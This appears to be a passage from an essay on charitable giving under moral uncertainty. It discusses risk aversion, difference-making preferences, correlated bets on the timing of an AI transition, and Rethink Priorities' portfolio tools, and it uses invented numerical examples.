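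Another problem with Weatherson's position is that it can condemn people for doing what they are certain is right. Tarsney imagines someone who is justifiably certain that she should favour her family and friends. If utilitarianism is true, Weatherson's position implies that she should act against that certainty. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to hold that what people should do depends at least partly on their moral beliefs, though that doesn't settle which rule to use.

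### Moral uncertainty and attitudes to risk

Two donors with the same moral view and the same forecasts can still choose differently because one of them dislikes risk. This difference can change a budget as much as the choice of rule. Suppose the donor with 100 units worries that held money may achieve nothing, and so counts it at half its expected value on every view. With her original credences, she would then spend 82 units early under averaging instead of 53. She should check that she hasn't already lowered b for the same reason, since b includes the chance of losing the money but not her dislike of that risk.

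Rethink Priorities distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion, which can favour different periods. A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world has a reason to fund protection against catastrophes. One who wants a high chance of making a difference herself will usually prefer malaria nets. One who dislikes unknown probabilities will avoid most work whose benefits arrive after the transition, because nobody knows how likely those benefits are.

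Wanting a high chance of making a difference is the difference-making risk aversion mentioned earlier. Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and Will MacAskill have argued that it can conflict with wanting the world to be better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if a donor does nothing, the value of the world is equally likely to be 0 or 10.

| | World would have been at 0 | World would have been at 10 |
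|---|---|---|
| Safe grant | Adds 1, ends at 1 | Adds 1, ends at 11 |
| Bold grant | Adds 12, ends at 12 | Subtracts 8, ends at 2 |

The safe grant leaves the world at 1 or 11 and the bold grant leaves it at 2 or 12, with equal chances in each case. Someone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer the bold grant. A donor who strongly wants to avoid doing harm may choose the safe one, because she is judging her own contribution.

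Such donors can also defeat their own purposes as a group. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or fund a separate long shot with a 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option to be confident of making a difference, they save 1,000 lives. If they all fund long shots with independent chances, each donor will probably save no one, but together they will save 2,000 lives on average, with about a 93% chance of saving more than 1,000.

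Preferring near-term work may still be reasonable. A donor may think that the supposed 1% chance is really one in a million, or that she owes something to people she can reliably help. But if her only reason is that she dislikes the risk of making no difference, she should consider how her grant fits with what other donors fund. She can also look for safer projects within the same cause. Air filtration and protective equipment, for instance, are useful even if no catastrophic pandemic occurs. Rethink Priorities suggests that donors who fund work on catastrophic risks may undervalue such projects, because the field attracts people who tend to tolerate risk.

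### Bets on the same forecast

The group's advantage depends on the long shots being independent, as did the 65% chance that a funder with ten 10% long shots would have at least one success. Suppose instead that all ten can work only if the transition comes before 2032, which has a 50% chance, and that each then has a 20% chance of success. Every project still has a 10% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%, and no number of similar projects could raise it above 50%. This matters to a donor who is averse to making no difference, but not to one who only maximises expected successes.

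Funding different kinds of work therefore isn't enough to spread the risk. Rethink Priorities imagines a funder that supports vaccines, disease surveillance, protective equipment and policy advocacy, all of which need a government that cares about biosecurity. When a new government loses interest, all four suffer at about the same time. Spending in two periods can have the same weakness. If a donor pays for urgent preparations for a transition in 2027 and holds the rest of her money in AI shares, much of her plan may depend on AI advancing quickly. Adding iron to flour, by contrast, would help people even if AI fell short of expectations.

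Rethink Priorities has built two tools that let donors try out some of these choices. Its Moral Parliament Tool shows how a parliament of moral views would allocate money, given a user's credences. Its Portfolio Builder Tool constructs a set of grants from a budget, attitudes to risk and assumptions about the available projects. The organisation reports that these portfolios "vary widely with decision theories" and with settings such as risk aversion. This fits the invented example, but the organisation doesn't quantify the variation. It has also proposed testing rules on simple cases where people feel fairly sure which decision is best. This could expose a bad rule without first settling the regress, though people who disagree about the cases will draw different conclusions from the test.

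The portfolio tool assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, so Rethink Priorities advises caution when using it for charities within one cause and has proposed a version that lets users enter correlations. A donor can do a crude check without software by writing down the forecast that each grant depends on and adding up how much of her money would be wasted if that forecast were wrong.
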